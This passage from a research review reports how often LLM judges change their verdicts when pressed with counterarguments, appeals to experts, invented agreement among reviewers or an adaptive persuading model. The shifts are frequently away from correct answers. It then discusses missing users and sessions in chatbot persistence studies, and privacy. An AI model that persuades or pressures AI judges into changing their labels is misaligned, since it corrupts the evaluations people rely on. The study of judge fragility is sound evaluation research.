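| Counterargument | 19.4% | 24.0% | 5.8% | 10.0% |
| Appeal to an expert | 21.5% | 26.0% | 6.2% | 12.7% |
| Invented agreement among reviewers | 32.3% | 43.5% | 22.0% | 39.6% |
| A language model that adapts its arguments | 30.5% | 54.5% | 10.2% | 44.5% |

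The paper's headline ranges are higher, at 25 to 71 per cent for fixed challenges and 62 to 91 per cent for the adaptive persuader. Asking again or making trivial changes to the prompt altered only 2 to 9 per cent of verdicts.

Repeating any one of the first three challenges had almost no further effect after the second turn, whereas the adaptive persuader kept changing verdicts until the end. Where the right answer was known, 56 to 63 per cent of the changes under fixed challenges were away from it, compared with 70 per cent under adaptive pressure.

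These rates come from items that the researchers chose because they were hard. On a more typical sample from one dataset, fixed challenges changed verdicts 5 to 13 percentage points less often, though the adaptive persuader did about as well as before. The study didn't compare the judges with human annotators, who might also change their verdicts when challenged. Most LLM judges never face a challenge, because they read a transcript and return a label. The experiment also didn't test whether persuasive messages inside the transcript can sway a judge who isn't their target.

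*Jagged Judges* found that verdicts were most likely to change on items where the nine models had disagreed before any challenge. Researchers could therefore look for fragile labels by running several judges on the same conversations and sending the ones the judges disagree about to human annotators.

### People and sessions missing from the record

Accurate labels can still give a misleading result if the users missing from the data differ from those who remain. The next table compares a chatbot that makes one offer with two invented versions of a chatbot that makes five. In the first version, annoyed users leave. In the second, some users close the chat and then buy on the company's website to stop the offers, so the chat log doesn't record their purchases.

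| | One offer | Five offers, annoyed users leave | Five offers, some buy elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users at the start | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Buy in the chat | 15 | 15 | 10 |
| Refuse until the end | 85 | 45 | 75 |
| Leave and never buy | 0 | 40 | 0 |
| Leave and buy on the website | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| Buyers among all users | 15% | 15% | 25% |
| Buyers among users who stayed | 15% | 25% | 12% |

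A researcher who looks only at people who stayed would conclude that persistence raises sales in the first version, where it actually has no effect, and lowers them in the second, where it actually raises them by 10 percentage points.

Researchers can show how much the missing people matter by counting them all as refusals and then all as purchases. The resulting range is 15 to 55 per cent in the first version and 10 to 25 per cent in the second. Both ranges include the true figure, but they are too wide to show how making five offers compares with making one. To narrow them, researchers would need to follow people up outside the chat.

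Routine data cleaning can remove the same people. Chu and colleagues started with 553 transcripts donated by users of Replika and Character.AI, and kept 145 after excluding detached role-play and conversations too short to analyse. That was reasonable for their purposes, but in a study of persistence, a very short conversation might be short because the user left after the chatbot's second push. A few very long transcripts can then dominate the remaining data. The 47 from Replika had a median of 30 turns and an average of 564.

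Companies' logs often don't link a person's sessions, and research datasets seldom do. Without those links, researchers can't see when an offer is repeated from one day to the next, and resampling by conversation treats one person's ten sessions as ten independent cases. In one of the public collections that Schessl analysed, 303 of the 439 speakers took part in more than one conversation.

Recruiting participants in advance makes it easier to link sessions. Chu and colleagues also used data from 110 people who talked to a GPT-4.1 chatbot with memory once a week for four weeks. The analysis has 386 of the 440 transcripts there would have been if everyone had completed every session. People who know that researchers will read their messages may also behave differently from ordinary users.

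Privacy restricts what researchers can collect and what they can do with it. Schessl published the results of every test but not the conversations, so nobody else can check the labels against the text. Okatsu and colleagues used only models they could run themselves, to avoid sending sensitive chats to an outside company. An operator could count refusals and repeated offers on its own systems, link sessions with a random code, and publish only the totals. Outsiders would then have to trust the operator's labels, unless an independent auditor could read a sample of the conversations.
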